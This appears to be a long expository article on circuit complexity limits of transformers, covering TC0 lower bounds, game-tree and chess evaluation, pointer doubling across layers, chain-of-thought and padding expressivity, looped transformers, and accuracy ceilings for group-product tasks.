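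Razborov and Rudich identified one obstacle to proving lower bounds on circuit size. Most known proofs are what they called natural proofs, which yield an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random functions. If common cryptographic assumptions hold, small threshold circuits can compute functions that no such test can distinguish from random ones, so no natural proof can establish a lower bound against those circuits. *Quantum circuit lower bounds in the magic hierarchy* (2025) places this barrier at threshold circuits with four levels. A bound for three levels would not undermine those assumptions, but complexity theorists have tried to prove one for more than a decade without success.

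Even a very weak lower bound would be enough to prove that TC0 circuits cannot evaluate game trees of unlimited depth. Allender and Koucký observed that a balanced tree with n endings consists of about √n subtrees with √n endings each, plus a top part that combines their values. Suppose TC0 circuits could evaluate trees of size n with n³ gates. Using them on the pieces would take about √n · (√n)³ = n² gates and double the depth. Repeating the step gives n^1.5, then n^1.25, and the exponent approaches 1 while the depth remains constant. So if TC0 contains the problem, it can solve it with n^1.01 gates, and a proof that n^1.01 is too few would separate TC0 from NC1. *Tight Correlation Bounds for Circuits Between AC0 and TC0* (2023) treats this as evidence that such bounds must be hard to prove, since a modest improvement on the known superlinear bounds for certain NC1-complete problems would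 separate the two classes.

The conjectures in the table's last column are old and widely believed, but a development in 2026 gave some reason for caution. Many hardness results assume the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical constraints, takes exponential time. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false, although its author had not checked the proof himself. The announced proof does not place any of the table's problems in TC0.

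Lower bounds also advanced in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that the permanent of a matrix has no polynomial-size circuits made of addition and multiplication gates. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, suggests that the proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier because they end in a diagonalisation, an older technique that constructs a function to differ from every circuit on a list. The new bound applies to arithmetic circuits and does not imply a bound for threshold circuits.

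### When positions can recur

Many lines of play lead to the same position, so a game is often much smaller as a graph than as a tree. Suppose players face 40 choices in a row, each between two moves that create different positions, and both positions then lead to the same one. The graph has 121 positions, while the tree has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, lines of play.

An algorithm can find the winner in such a graph by working backwards. It first marks the positions the first player has already won. It then marks every position where the first player has a move to a marked position, and every position where all the opponent's moves lead to marked ones. Repeating this until nothing changes takes at most n rounds for n positions, so the problem is in P. Each round depends on the one before, and nobody knows a way to shorten the process much in general. The first player's positions work like OR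 gates in a circuit and the opponent's like AND gates, and many other gates may use the same gate's output. Ladner proved in 1975 that evaluating a circuit is complete for P, and deciding the winner in a game graph is too, for essentially the same reason.

Adversarial look-ahead differs from reachability more than the table suggests. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes the classes TC¹, TC² and so on, which allow depth proportional to log n, (log n)² and higher powers. Their union is called TC or NC. Reachability is in TC¹ because a circuit can join short routes into longer ones, so a transformer whose number of layers grew with log n could solve it. If NC differs from P, game graphs lie outside all these classes, and the same transformer could not solve game graphs of every size. The difference disappears when the number of plies is fixed, because a circuit can then process every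 position in parallel with one round of marking per ply, which puts the problem back in AC⁰.

Chance has much the same effect as an opponent. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state, and the next state is random, with known probabilities. If r is the reward for an action and p the probability of each next state, the value of state s with t steps left is

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₋₁(s′)],

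where the maximum is over actions a and the sum over next states s′.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan when actions have random outcomes is complete for P, whether the agent plans for a limited number of steps, discounts later rewards or cares about the long-run average. If the reward for reaching a goal is 1, a state is worth exactly 1 if some action has only outcomes that are also worth 1. The choice of action is therefore an OR and the random outcome is an AND, as in a game against an opponent.

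If every action has only one possible result, the ANDs disappear. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this deterministic case has fast parallel algorithms. For a limited number of steps, a circuit can combine the best plan from s to a midpoint with the best plan from there to the end, for all midpoints at once. Planning over a fixed number of steps is easier still and lies in TC0 even with random outcomes. This is an inference from the equation above, since each step requires only multiplying, adding many numbers and taking a maximum, all of which constant-depth threshold circuits can do.

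If the agent cannot fully observe the state, planning over a limited number of steps becomes complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. PSPACE is provably larger than L, which contains uniform TC0. A fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot solve this planning problem in general, regardless of how the open questions about smaller classes are resolved.

### Chess on larger boards

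A chess network receives only the position on the board, not a tree or graph of positions. To study how difficulty grows, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein generalised chess to n × n boards in 1981 and proved that deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. This means that every method takes exponential time on some boards. Working backwards through all possible positions does so because their number grows exponentially with the number of squares.

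EXPTIME is provably larger than P, which contains uniform TC0, so no single fixed-depth transformer can name the winner correctly on boards of every size. This result does not depend on any conjecture. It would still hold if the transformer wrote out a polynomial number of intermediate tokens, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with that many tokens solve exactly the problems in P. The same limit applies to any conventional program that runs in polynomial time. Perfect play on large boards is therefore hard for every practical method, so the theorem does not show that a transformer is worse at chess than a search program.

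Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version has no rule like the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each player without a capture or pawn move. With a polynomial limit on the number of moves, the problem is in PSPACE, and Storer proved in 1983 that it can still be as hard as any problem in that class. Even with this limit, the problem is provably outside uniform TC0.

Looking a fixed number of plies ahead is again much easier. On an n × n board, a position has at most polynomially many legal moves, so there are polynomially many lines of d plies for any fixed d. A constant-depth circuit can check in parallel whether each line is legal. For example, it can test whether pieces block a rook's path by taking an AND over the squares between the rook and its destination. It can then combine the results with d alternating levels of OR and AND. Deciding whether White can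 force mate within d plies is therefore an AC0 problem for every fixed d. This construction is an inference from the rules of chess and the definition of AC0, and its circuit size grows roughly as the number of legal moves to the power d.

### What changes on an 8 × 8 board

On a board of fixed size, even perfect chess play has a shallow circuit, because a lookup table can store the correct result for every position and a circuit needs only three levels to read it. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements, and a few more bits record whose turn it is, castling rights and similar details. Most arrangements break the rules, but Tromp estimated that about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions are legal, and a table of only those would still be far too large to build. The circuit classes do not measure how small a circuit of a given depth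 can be for a single board size, which is what matters for real chess.

The depth hierarchy theorem shows how far apart the two kinds of claim can be. For a three-ply tree with n = 27,000 and d = 3, the bound of Rossman and colleagues rules out two-level circuits with up to five gates. The direct count above shows that an exact two-level circuit for the same tree needs about 2 × 10⁴⁴ gates. The theorem also covers approximate answers, which explains part of the difference, but its constants were not meant for trees of this size.

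Results about inputs that grow without limit can also make a problem of bounded size look harder than it is. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity in graphs with up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion points.

Completeness also concerns the worst case. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof encodes a computation in specially constructed positions on large boards, and the human or engine games used to train a network may contain nothing like them. The network can be wrong about such positions and still be right nearly always in ordinary play.

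Even in the game tree of 27,000 endings, the typical answer can be easy to guess. Suppose each ending is independently a win for the first player with probability p. Working up through the three plies gives these results:

| Chance that an ending is a win | Chance that the first player wins the tree |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 7% | 56% |
| 10% | 99.99% |

At 5% or 10%, a circuit that ignores the endings and always gives the same answer is right at least 98% of the time. The details have much effect on the result only in a narrow range between those two percentages. Rossman and colleagues had to choose the number of moves at each ply so that wins and losses were almost equally common, which makes their trees hard to guess. Even then, the value of one well-chosen opening move predicts the value of the whole tree slightly better than chance. Endings in real chess are also far from independent.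 A player who is a queen ahead will win most of the lines below, so counting the pieces often gives the right result without any look-ahead.

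## How far ahead a given number of layers can look

In his essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge argues informally, from the fixed number of layers alone, that a network can hardly search during a forward pass. In his terms, a direct optimiser works out the best response to each new situation on the spot, as tree search does. An amortised optimiser has learned from many solved examples a function that maps a new situation straight to an answer. Training might produce a network that runs a direct optimiser inside a forward pass, even though the pass itself looks like amortised optimisation.

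Millidge thinks current architectures make direct optimisation difficult. Direct optimisers usually need many iterations, whereas a transformer's forward pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for the branching computations of tree search. He says he is fairly uncertain and that larger networks or new architectures could change his assessment. As a possible early exception, he mentions that language models can learn to solve linear regression within a pass, perhaps by running an iterative algorithm internally.

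A commenter in the LessWrong thread *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* replied that the link between optimisation and iteration comes from graph search. The commenter argued that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires, and that the large space of networks without loops may well contain one. Another commenter, closer to Millidge's view, thought deliberation plausibly needs some recurrence, leaving aside extremely deep networks.

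Nobody in this exchange gave a number for how far ahead a given depth can look. The argument sets a limit on look-ahead only with an added premise about how many steps a given depth allows. The simplest such premise is that looking k steps ahead takes k layers. This is false for path following, though it sounds reasonable because each step seems to need the result of the one before.

### Doubling on a path of eight nodes

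For example, a path might run through nodes 1 to 8 in order. The input has one position for each node, and each position stores a pointer, initially to the next node in the path. Node 8 points to itself. In every layer, each position looks up the node it points to and replaces its own pointer with that node's pointer.

| Node | Pointer at the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
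|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The number of steps a pointer spans doubles with each layer, reaching two after layer 1, four after layer 2 and eight after layer 3, unless the path ends first. Three layers are enough to find the end of the path from node 1, while a method that adds one step per layer needs six. For a path of 1,000 steps, doubling needs 10 layers and the one-step method needs 999.

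Attention can do each lookup in one layer. At each position, the query is the name in the node's pointer, the key is the node's own name, and the value is the node's pointer. If matching names get a high enough score, softmax puts almost all the weight on the right position. Each vector only needs room for two names, each about log n bits long.

Doubling works because the network can compute a later part of the path before an earlier one. Layer 1 finds that node 7 comes two steps after node 5 before any layer has established that the path from node 1 passes through node 5. As a result, much of the work is wasted, and only seven of the 24 lookups across the three layers contribute to the answer for node 1.

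### Chains of references in a text

In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that doubling can still work under a language model's mask. In their task, each hop goes from the current letter to its most recent earlier occurrence, and then to the letter right after that. The string baebcabebdea ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so the first hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so the second hop gives c.

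A masked transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can make k hops. It needs one attention head per layer and vectors with a constant number of entries, each of about log N bits for a text of N letters. A single hop takes two layers, and each further layer roughly doubles the range, so L layers can make up to 2^(L−1) − 1 hops, which is 127 for eight layers. The theorem assumes that the feed-forward part of each layer can compute any function of the vector at its position, so the result covers how far information can travel but not how large those feed-forward parts would have to be.

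Every hop goes to the left, so each position can work out its own chain from letters the mask allows it to read. But in the chained tables that Chen and colleagues studied, the mask hides the values that a position would need to join two tables in advance. At moderate width, the number of layers there has to grow in step with the number of tables.

The premise also holds for recurrent networks, which read a text from left to right and carry a memory of limited size. Sanford and colleagues show that, to make k hops, such a network needs either at least k layers or vectors whose size grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶. Similar limits apply to several kinds of attention that save compute by not comparing all pairs of positions. The lack of recurrence that worried Millidge is thus less of a handicap than it seems, at least for this task. A shallow transformer can follow a long chain because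 it processes all positions at once.

Whether any method could beat doubling depends on a conjecture from distributed computing. It concerns many machines that compute in rounds and exchange messages after each round, where each machine has much less memory than the input takes up. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, the number of rounds these machines need to tell a single ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes grows at least in proportion to log N. Nobody has proved this, but all attempts to find a faster method for connectivity problems of this kind have failed.

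Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. One machine per token prepares the queries, keys and values, one machine per pair of tokens computes that pair's score, and others route the vectors and add up the results. A transformer that made k hops with far fewer than log k layers would therefore give a fast method for the ring problem. If the conjecture is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. This bound holds when k grows as a power of N, up to √N, and the number of heads times the vector size stays below k by a factor that grows as a small power of k.

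Any formula that relates depth to look-ahead needs some limit on width. Without one, a single vector could hold the entire input, so attention could gather everything in one position and the idealised feed-forward part could compute the answer there. The bound also does not specify the constant, so it allows a network to extend its range by a factor of three per layer instead of two.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe when that happens in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*. Suppose a text lists the facts a→b, b→c, c→d and d→e in some order and ends with a question about what comes four steps after a. In layer 1, one position for each fact collects both of its names. In later layers, a position copies everything from any earlier position that shares a name with it.

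If c→d comes after both b→c and d→e, its position shares a name with each of them in layer 2, so it ends up with b, c, d and e. In the same layer, the question, which began with only a, gets b from the first fact. In layer 3 the question shares b with the position of c→d and gets e from it, so three layers have covered four steps.

If the facts appear in their natural order, the mask hides d→e from c→d, so the position of c→d holds only b, c and d after layer 2. The question's position can then reach only as far as d, which is three steps. One third of the possible orders of the four facts put c→d after both b→c and d→e. The three-layer models that Tian and colleagues trained succeeded mostly on these orders.

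L layers cover at least 2^(L−1) − 1 steps in any order and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps in the best order. For eight layers, these bounds are 127 and 1,093 steps. A position's stretch triples in length when the position joins it to one on each side. The question can collect up to 3^(L−1) names this way, but about half come before the starting point and don't help.

The upper limit applies to networks that move information only by these matching rules, and the analysis assumes vectors can be as large as needed. With eight layers, a position may have to store 2,187 names. Sanford and colleagues' construction uses vectors of constant size because it keeps a few pointers and drops the letters in between.

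### Testing whether a goal is within reach

When there are several moves to choose from, a single pointer is no longer enough, because two steps can end in many places. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) replace the pointer with a list of all the nodes within reach. Their network writes out a depth-first search of a graph, making one move per forward pass. The ordinary version moves to an unvisited neighbour, or goes back a step if there is none. The deeper version first tests which unvisited neighbours can reach the goal within a certain number of steps, and prefers those.

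With k layers, where k is at least 3, the work divides up as follows:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the two ends of each link in one record and copies the goal |
| 2 | Collects the direct successors of each node |
| 3 to k − 1 | Doubles the radius of every list, once per layer |
| k | Checks which neighbours have the goal on their list and picks a move |

To double the number of steps a list covers, the network adds up the lists of all the nodes on it. If every list covers four steps, the sum covers eight. With k layers, the network can do this k − 3 times, so the lists extend 2^(k−3) steps from each neighbour. The move to the neighbour adds one more step, so the horizon is 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 33 for eight layers.

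The test gives only a yes or no for each neighbour, so one that is 32 steps from the goal passes, as does one right next to it. The network takes the first neighbour that passes, in a fixed order. The test also measures distances in the whole graph, including nodes the search has already visited. For these reasons, Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that a longer horizon shortens the search by the same factor. They give a separate guarantee for a stronger policy that always picks the neighbour closest to the goal.

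Even one step of search is hard for a single layer. The two ends of a link occupy different positions in the input, so the output position reads them before any layer has paired them up. Ma and Sojoudi prove that on graphs with about N² links, the product of heads, vector size and bits in a single layer must grow at least in proportion to N². With two layers, a product proportional to N log N is enough for ordinary depth-first search.

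For eight layers, the results compare like this:

| Source | Task | Steps with L layers | With 8 layers | What a position stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues | Follow references back through a text | 2^(L−1) − 1 | 127 | A few pointers |
| Tian and colleagues | Follow facts given in some order | 2^(L−1) − 1 to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 | 127 to 1,093 | Up to 3^(L−1) names |
| Ma and Sojoudi | Test whether a goal is within reach | 1 + 2^(L−3) | 33 | A number for every node |

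The range runs from 127 to 1,093 because, with a mask, the order of the facts determines which positions can read which. Ma and Sojoudi's network has no mask, so order makes no difference. Its horizon is shorter because three of its eight layers are used for other things, and no one has shown that eight layers could not look further. It also solves a harder problem, which requires a wider network. Each link has its own record, and each record holds one number per node, so a graph with N² links requires about N³ numbers in every layer.

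### Depth that grows with the input

By these formulas, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Merrill and Sabharwal use this relationship in looped transformers, which can repeat the same block of layers more times on longer inputs without changing the weights. An earlier construction by Liu and colleagues needed new weights for every input length.

One of the two problems is recognising regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one letter at a time. The machine takes n steps to read n letters, but the network can process the letters in parallel. Each letter can be represented by a small table giving the next state for every current state, and the tables for two neighbouring letters combine into one table of the same size. The network can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then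 combine the resulting tables in pairs, and repeat until one table covers the whole string. The same method solves the NC1-complete path-following problem with five rows.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for this if the layers may have different weights. It is therefore guaranteed to handle up to 64 letters with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round the logarithm up. A better construction might handle more letters with the same number of layers.

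The other problem is reachability. Let B(i, j) mean that a route of at most 2^m steps leads from i to j. A route of at most twice that length exists if B(i, k) and B(k, j) both hold for some midpoint k. The network tries every midpoint, using a separate filler token for each combination of i, k and j. One layer checks the two halves at each of these tokens, and the next checks whether any midpoint worked. Each doubling therefore takes two layers, and the complete network has 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points. Most of the 18 work out which combination each token stands for, so an eight-layer network could not complete this step.

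The figures of 128 points for 32 layers and 2.1 billion for 80 layers come from this construction. It also needs n³ filler tokens for a graph of n points, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. A network that reads a million tokens has room for a graph of at most 99 points in this format, which 32 layers can handle, so the number of tokens would limit the graph's size long before the number of layers did.

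Sanford and colleagues solve a related problem with much less width. They construct a transformer that finds the connected parts of a graph in a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between two points in the same part, regardless of how many points the graph has. The vector size can be an arbitrarily small power of the input length. The result covers graphs whose links run in both directions, whereas many moves in games cannot be undone.

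A looped block can either double the distance it searches with each loop or extend it by one step, and which it does depends on training. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies whether a block trained with a certain number of loops can solve harder connectivity problems when it runs for more loops. The input is a matrix P that spreads weight from each point to its neighbours, and high powers of P show which points are connected. A block that squared its current matrix in each loop would compute P², P⁴ and P⁸, while one that multiplied it by P would compute P², P³ and P⁴.

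### Where doubling stops helping

Millidge's argument about branching is stronger than his argument about recurrence. A complete game tree with b moves in each position and k plies has b^k endings. The logarithm of b^k is k·log b, so a depth proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size is still proportional to k. With 30 moves per position, eight plies lead to about 656 billion endings, and a method that halved the problem in each layer would take about 39 layers. Plain minimax takes eight layers if one layer can compare all the moves in a position. Allender's three-level threshold circuits would be even shallower, but they may need more than polynomially many gates.

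Width limits the search even more. One layer of Leela's network holds 49,152 numbers, which would be enough for the 27,000 endings of a three-ply tree but not for the 810,000 of a four-ply tree. To look further, a network would have to ignore most moves. If it considered only two moves in each position, an eight-ply tree would have 256 endings.

A game given as a graph can be far smaller than its tree, but two stretches of play are then hard to join. Doubling works as long as a short summary describes what a stretch can lead to. The summary is one node's name for a path, a small table for a regular language, and a yes or no for each pair of points for reachability. With an opponent, the first player may be able to force the game into one of two positions, C or D, without being able to choose which. To join this stretch to the next, the network has to store the sets of positions into which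 the first player can force the game, and a game with n positions can have up to 2^n such sets.

This is why the obvious extension of doubling fails. Because solving game graphs is P-complete, no other method can handle all of them at a depth of log n, or any fixed power of it, unless NC equals P. Running the same layers repeatedly doesn't get around this limit, since Svete and colleagues prove that running a constant number of layers r times corresponds to a circuit whose depth is proportional to r. Particular games may still have shortcuts.

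Doubling also needs a place to store each stretch before the network has computed whether that stretch matters. In the eight-node example, the input supplies a position for every node. A chess network has an input position for every square, but its input doesn't include the boards that arise four or five plies later. Even on a forced line, it could calculate plies five to eight alongside plies one to four only if it already represented the likely board after ply four. A familiar mating pattern might make that possible, but none of these theorems covers such a case.

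Some searches offer no shortcut even with a single player, such as depth-first search that always tries neighbours in a fixed order. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies whether a looped block of attention can find, for each node except the start, the node from which such a search first reaches it. The paper proves that, unless NC equals P, the block cannot do this on every graph if the number of loops is bounded by a power of log n. The proof does not rule out a number of loops proportional to n. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network carries out a valid depth-first search on any graph, but it writes down each move and rereads the whole record before making the next.

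## What written intermediate steps add

Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network can finish a depth-first search of any length because each pass reads the moves that earlier passes wrote down. A language model that writes out its reasoning works the same way. The last layer produces a token, which is added to the input, and the next pass reads it in the first layer. The next pass can therefore start from a result that took all the layers of the previous pass to compute.

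A language model can also read the vectors it computed at earlier positions, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. For example, layer 10 is the first layer that can read what layer 9 computed at an earlier position. Only a written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, so a model that writes T tokens can perform T passes in sequence, each building on the one before.

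### One gate per token

Li and colleagues use this to evaluate circuits of any depth with a transformer of fixed depth. Each written token is the value of one gate. The vector for each position in the text stores what kind of gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the output becomes the next token. Their example has two inputs and two gates, x₃ = NOT x₁ and x₄ = x₂ AND x₃. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the passes go as follows:

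| Position | Token read | Next gate | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x₂ = 1 | NOT x₁ | 0 | x₃ = 1 |
| 3 | x₃ = 1 | x₂ AND x₃ | 1 and 1 | x₄ = 1 |

The AND gate takes the NOT gate's output as input, so the circuit has two levels, but each pass computes only one gate. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens no matter how many levels it has. The construction uses a fixed number of bits for each number and vectors whose size grows with log n.

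With a chain of thought, evaluating a game tree of wins and losses takes one token per gate. A tree with two moves per position and eight plies has 256 endings, which takes 255 two-input gates and therefore 255 tokens. With 30 moves per position, three plies already take 26,999 tokens. Doubling the number of plies squares the number of endings, so a chain of thought makes deep trees possible, but trees with many moves per position still take a large number of tokens.

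Larger vectors let each token do more. Li and colleagues prove that with vectors of polynomial size and about log n bits per number, T written tokens correspond exactly to a circuit of about T + 1 gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0. One such gate can compare all 30 moves in a position. It could even evaluate the whole tree if the number of plies is fixed, because that evaluation is in AC0, which TC0 contains. By this measure, written steps are necessary only when the number of plies grows with the input.

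### How much a chain of a given length can do

In Li and colleagues' construction, the position vectors contain the circuit, so every input length may need different weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a construction that uses the same weights for all lengths. Its transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. For each step, the transformer generates a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved.

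The transformer does not store the tape, so it works out the symbol in the current cell from earlier tokens. It adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then attends to the latest token that wrote there. But attention computes averages instead of sums, so position 5 comes out as 5/20 after 20 tokens and as 5/40 after 40. To make these match, the network puts x/i, 1/i, −x/i and −1/i into a vector, where x is the position and i the number of tokens, and rescales the vector to length 1, which removes the common factor 1/i. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 exactly when they represent the same position.

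With this method, simulating t steps of a Turing machine takes t tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove upper limits on what a transformer can compute by writing t tokens. An ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in about (n + t)² steps, apart from logarithmic factors, because each of the n + t passes attends to at most n + t positions. It can instead use about t + log n bits of memory by storing only the written tokens and recomputing everything else.

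| Tokens written on an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Search problem newly within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | – |
| About log n | At most TC0 | None |
| About n | All regular languages, among others | Following a path through columns of five points |
| About n² | Anything a Turing machine does in n² steps | Reachability |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly P | Who wins from a point of a game graph |

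For about log n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's memory bound only places the model in the class L, which would still allow path following in any graph. Li and colleagues rule that out if TC0 is smaller than L. With two possible tokens, there are only 2^(c log n) = n^c chains of length c log n. A circuit can check in parallel whether the model would write every token in each chain, then use the one chain that passes. This takes polynomially many gates and constant depth.

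The argument limits real models less than it seems to. With 65,536 possible tokens, there are n¹⁶ chains of length log₂ n, which is polynomial in n but far too many for any practical circuit to check. A short chain may therefore help a great deal on inputs of practical size.

The constructions assume saturated attention, a mask that hides the current position, and slightly more flexible layer normalisation than usual. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. None of the results shows that training will produce a model that uses its written steps this way.

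### How short a chain can be

The constructions write down every step, which leaves open whether a model could skip some. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with hard attention, the chain must grow in proportion to the input for PARITY, reachability, multiplication and finding a median. Chains only slightly longer than these minimums are enough.

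The proof that parity requires a long chain of written steps begins like Hahn's proof for a single pass. It fixes some of the input letters so that every vector in a forward pass depends on at most c of the remaining ones, where c does not grow with the input. Each written token then also depends on only a few letters, and fixing those determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most letters are still free. Changing one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so a chain that short cannot compute parity.

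PARITY is in TC0, and a transformer with softmax attention can solve it without any chain, so the bound depends on assuming hard attention. Amiri and colleagues argue that the bound still matters in practice, because training rarely finds weights for functions in which every input bit affects the answer. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that listed the running parity after every k-th bit. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3.

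In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) determine exactly how many steps a one-layer transformer needs to compute a function. One hard-attention head in effect goes down a list of guesses about the input, such as "the fifth letter is an a" or "the second letter is a c", and stops at the first correct one. A function's rank, which learning theorists introduced in 1989, is the smallest number of such lists that always suffices to work out the function's value, when each list can be chosen based on the earlier answers. Barceló and colleagues prove that the rank equals the smallest number of tokens, including the answer, that a transformer with one layer and one such head must write.

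One application is path following, where the input lists φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(n), and the model has to start from 1 and apply φ t times. The obvious method is to write φ(1), then φ(φ(1)), and so on. On long enough inputs, no shorter sequence of steps works, whatever the fixed number of attention heads. Finding the k-th 1 in a string of bits likewise takes k tokens.

A transformer with more layers needs fewer written steps. A pass with eight layers can follow 127 references in Sanford and colleagues' task, so a deep model could cover many steps of a path between one token and the next. Barceló and colleagues' result gives the length of the written chain when no pass can double the number of steps it covers with each layer.

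### Tokens without content

Filler tokens lengthen the text without recording intermediate results. Svete and colleagues found that adding polynomially many of them lets a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision solve exactly the problems in TC0. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) had already proved this for saturated attention.

The proof starts by writing a TC0 problem as a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. A formula with k variables gets nᵏ filler tokens, one for each combination of values, and each layer evaluates one more part of the formula for all combinations at once. To determine whether some value of a variable i makes a statement true, each filler token averages the statement's truth value over the tokens that have the same values for all the other variables, then checks whether the average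 exceeds 1/(2n).

In a game, the statement "there is a move i such that for every reply j there is a winning move k" has three variables, so checking it takes n³ filler tokens. Each "there is" and "for every" also takes a layer. Filler tokens let the transformer consider all the lines of play at once, but adding more of them does not replace these layers.

A written chain can do more than filler because its tokens depend on earlier passes. Filler tokens are known in advance, so the model can process them all in one pass, which adds width but no depth. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result, in which a model told to write dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately.

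### Looped layers and written steps

A looped transformer gains depth without writing intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that with polynomially many filler tokens and about (log n)^d loops, where n is the input length, such a transformer solves exactly the problems in TC^d.

A transformer can solve graph reachability, which is in TC¹, by looping its layers about log n times. Writing about log n tokens is not enough if TC⁰ is smaller than NL, because a token passes on much less information than a loop. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits, while a loop passes on a vector for every position, and a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers carries 65,536 bits. A TC⁰ circuit can try every possible chain of about log n tokens, but there are far too many possible sequences of vectors to try.

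With a polynomial number of written steps, a transformer can solve every problem in P, including the game graphs that (log n)^d loops can't solve unless NC equals P. Depth grows with the number of loops, so a transformer that looped a polynomial number of times should be able to solve the same problems, but it would also be as slow as the written chain. The main advantage of looping is that a few loops process all positions in parallel, while a chain of n² tokens takes n² sequential passes.

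In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to models that feed back a vector instead of a token as the next input. They show that any constant number of these steps still amounts to a constant-depth circuit. A vector can hold more than a token, so a problem may need fewer steps, but if no constant-depth circuit can solve the problem, the number of steps must still grow with the size of the input.

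### The ceiling of a task

The theorems so far concern solving a problem on every input, so a model could still fail too rarely for anyone to notice. He and colleagues therefore ask how accurate a transformer can be on random inputs if it cannot use its chain. Their answer is the task's ceiling, the highest accuracy that any threshold circuit of depth at most d and size at most nˢ can reach. The definition has to fix d and s before letting n grow, because for any single n a large enough lookup table gets every input right.

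The main example is multiplying a series of n elements from a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The group A5 consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce. Guessing the product is right one time in 60, and without written steps a fixed-depth transformer can beat that only by an amount that vanishes as n grows. This result relies on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, in which TC0 circuits fail at all large input lengths and not just at infinitely many.

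The proof randomizes any series g₁, …, gₙ by drawing random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. In the product, each hᵢ cancels with the next hᵢ⁻¹, which leaves h₀⁻¹yhₙ, where y is the original product. Knowing h₀ and hₙ is enough to recover y. If a constant-depth circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random series, it could process many randomized copies of a hard series in parallel, and counting its answers would reveal y. A constant-depth circuit would then solve the A5 problem on every input.

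Other groups have higher ceilings because counting gives part or all of the answer. He and colleagues compared them with four-layer transformers that they had trained to answer without a chain:

| Group | Guessing | Ceiling | Trained without a chain, 128 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |
| S5, all 120 permutations of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |
| A4 × Z5, even permutations of four objects paired with numbers modulo 5 | 1/60 | 1 | About 1/4 |
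| Z60, addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |

For S5, counting the odd permutations shows whether the product is even or odd, which halves the number of candidates. For A4 × Z5, a shallow circuit can compute the whole product, but training did not find one. The models learned only the part of the product that does not depend on the order of the elements and guessed among the four remaining possibilities.

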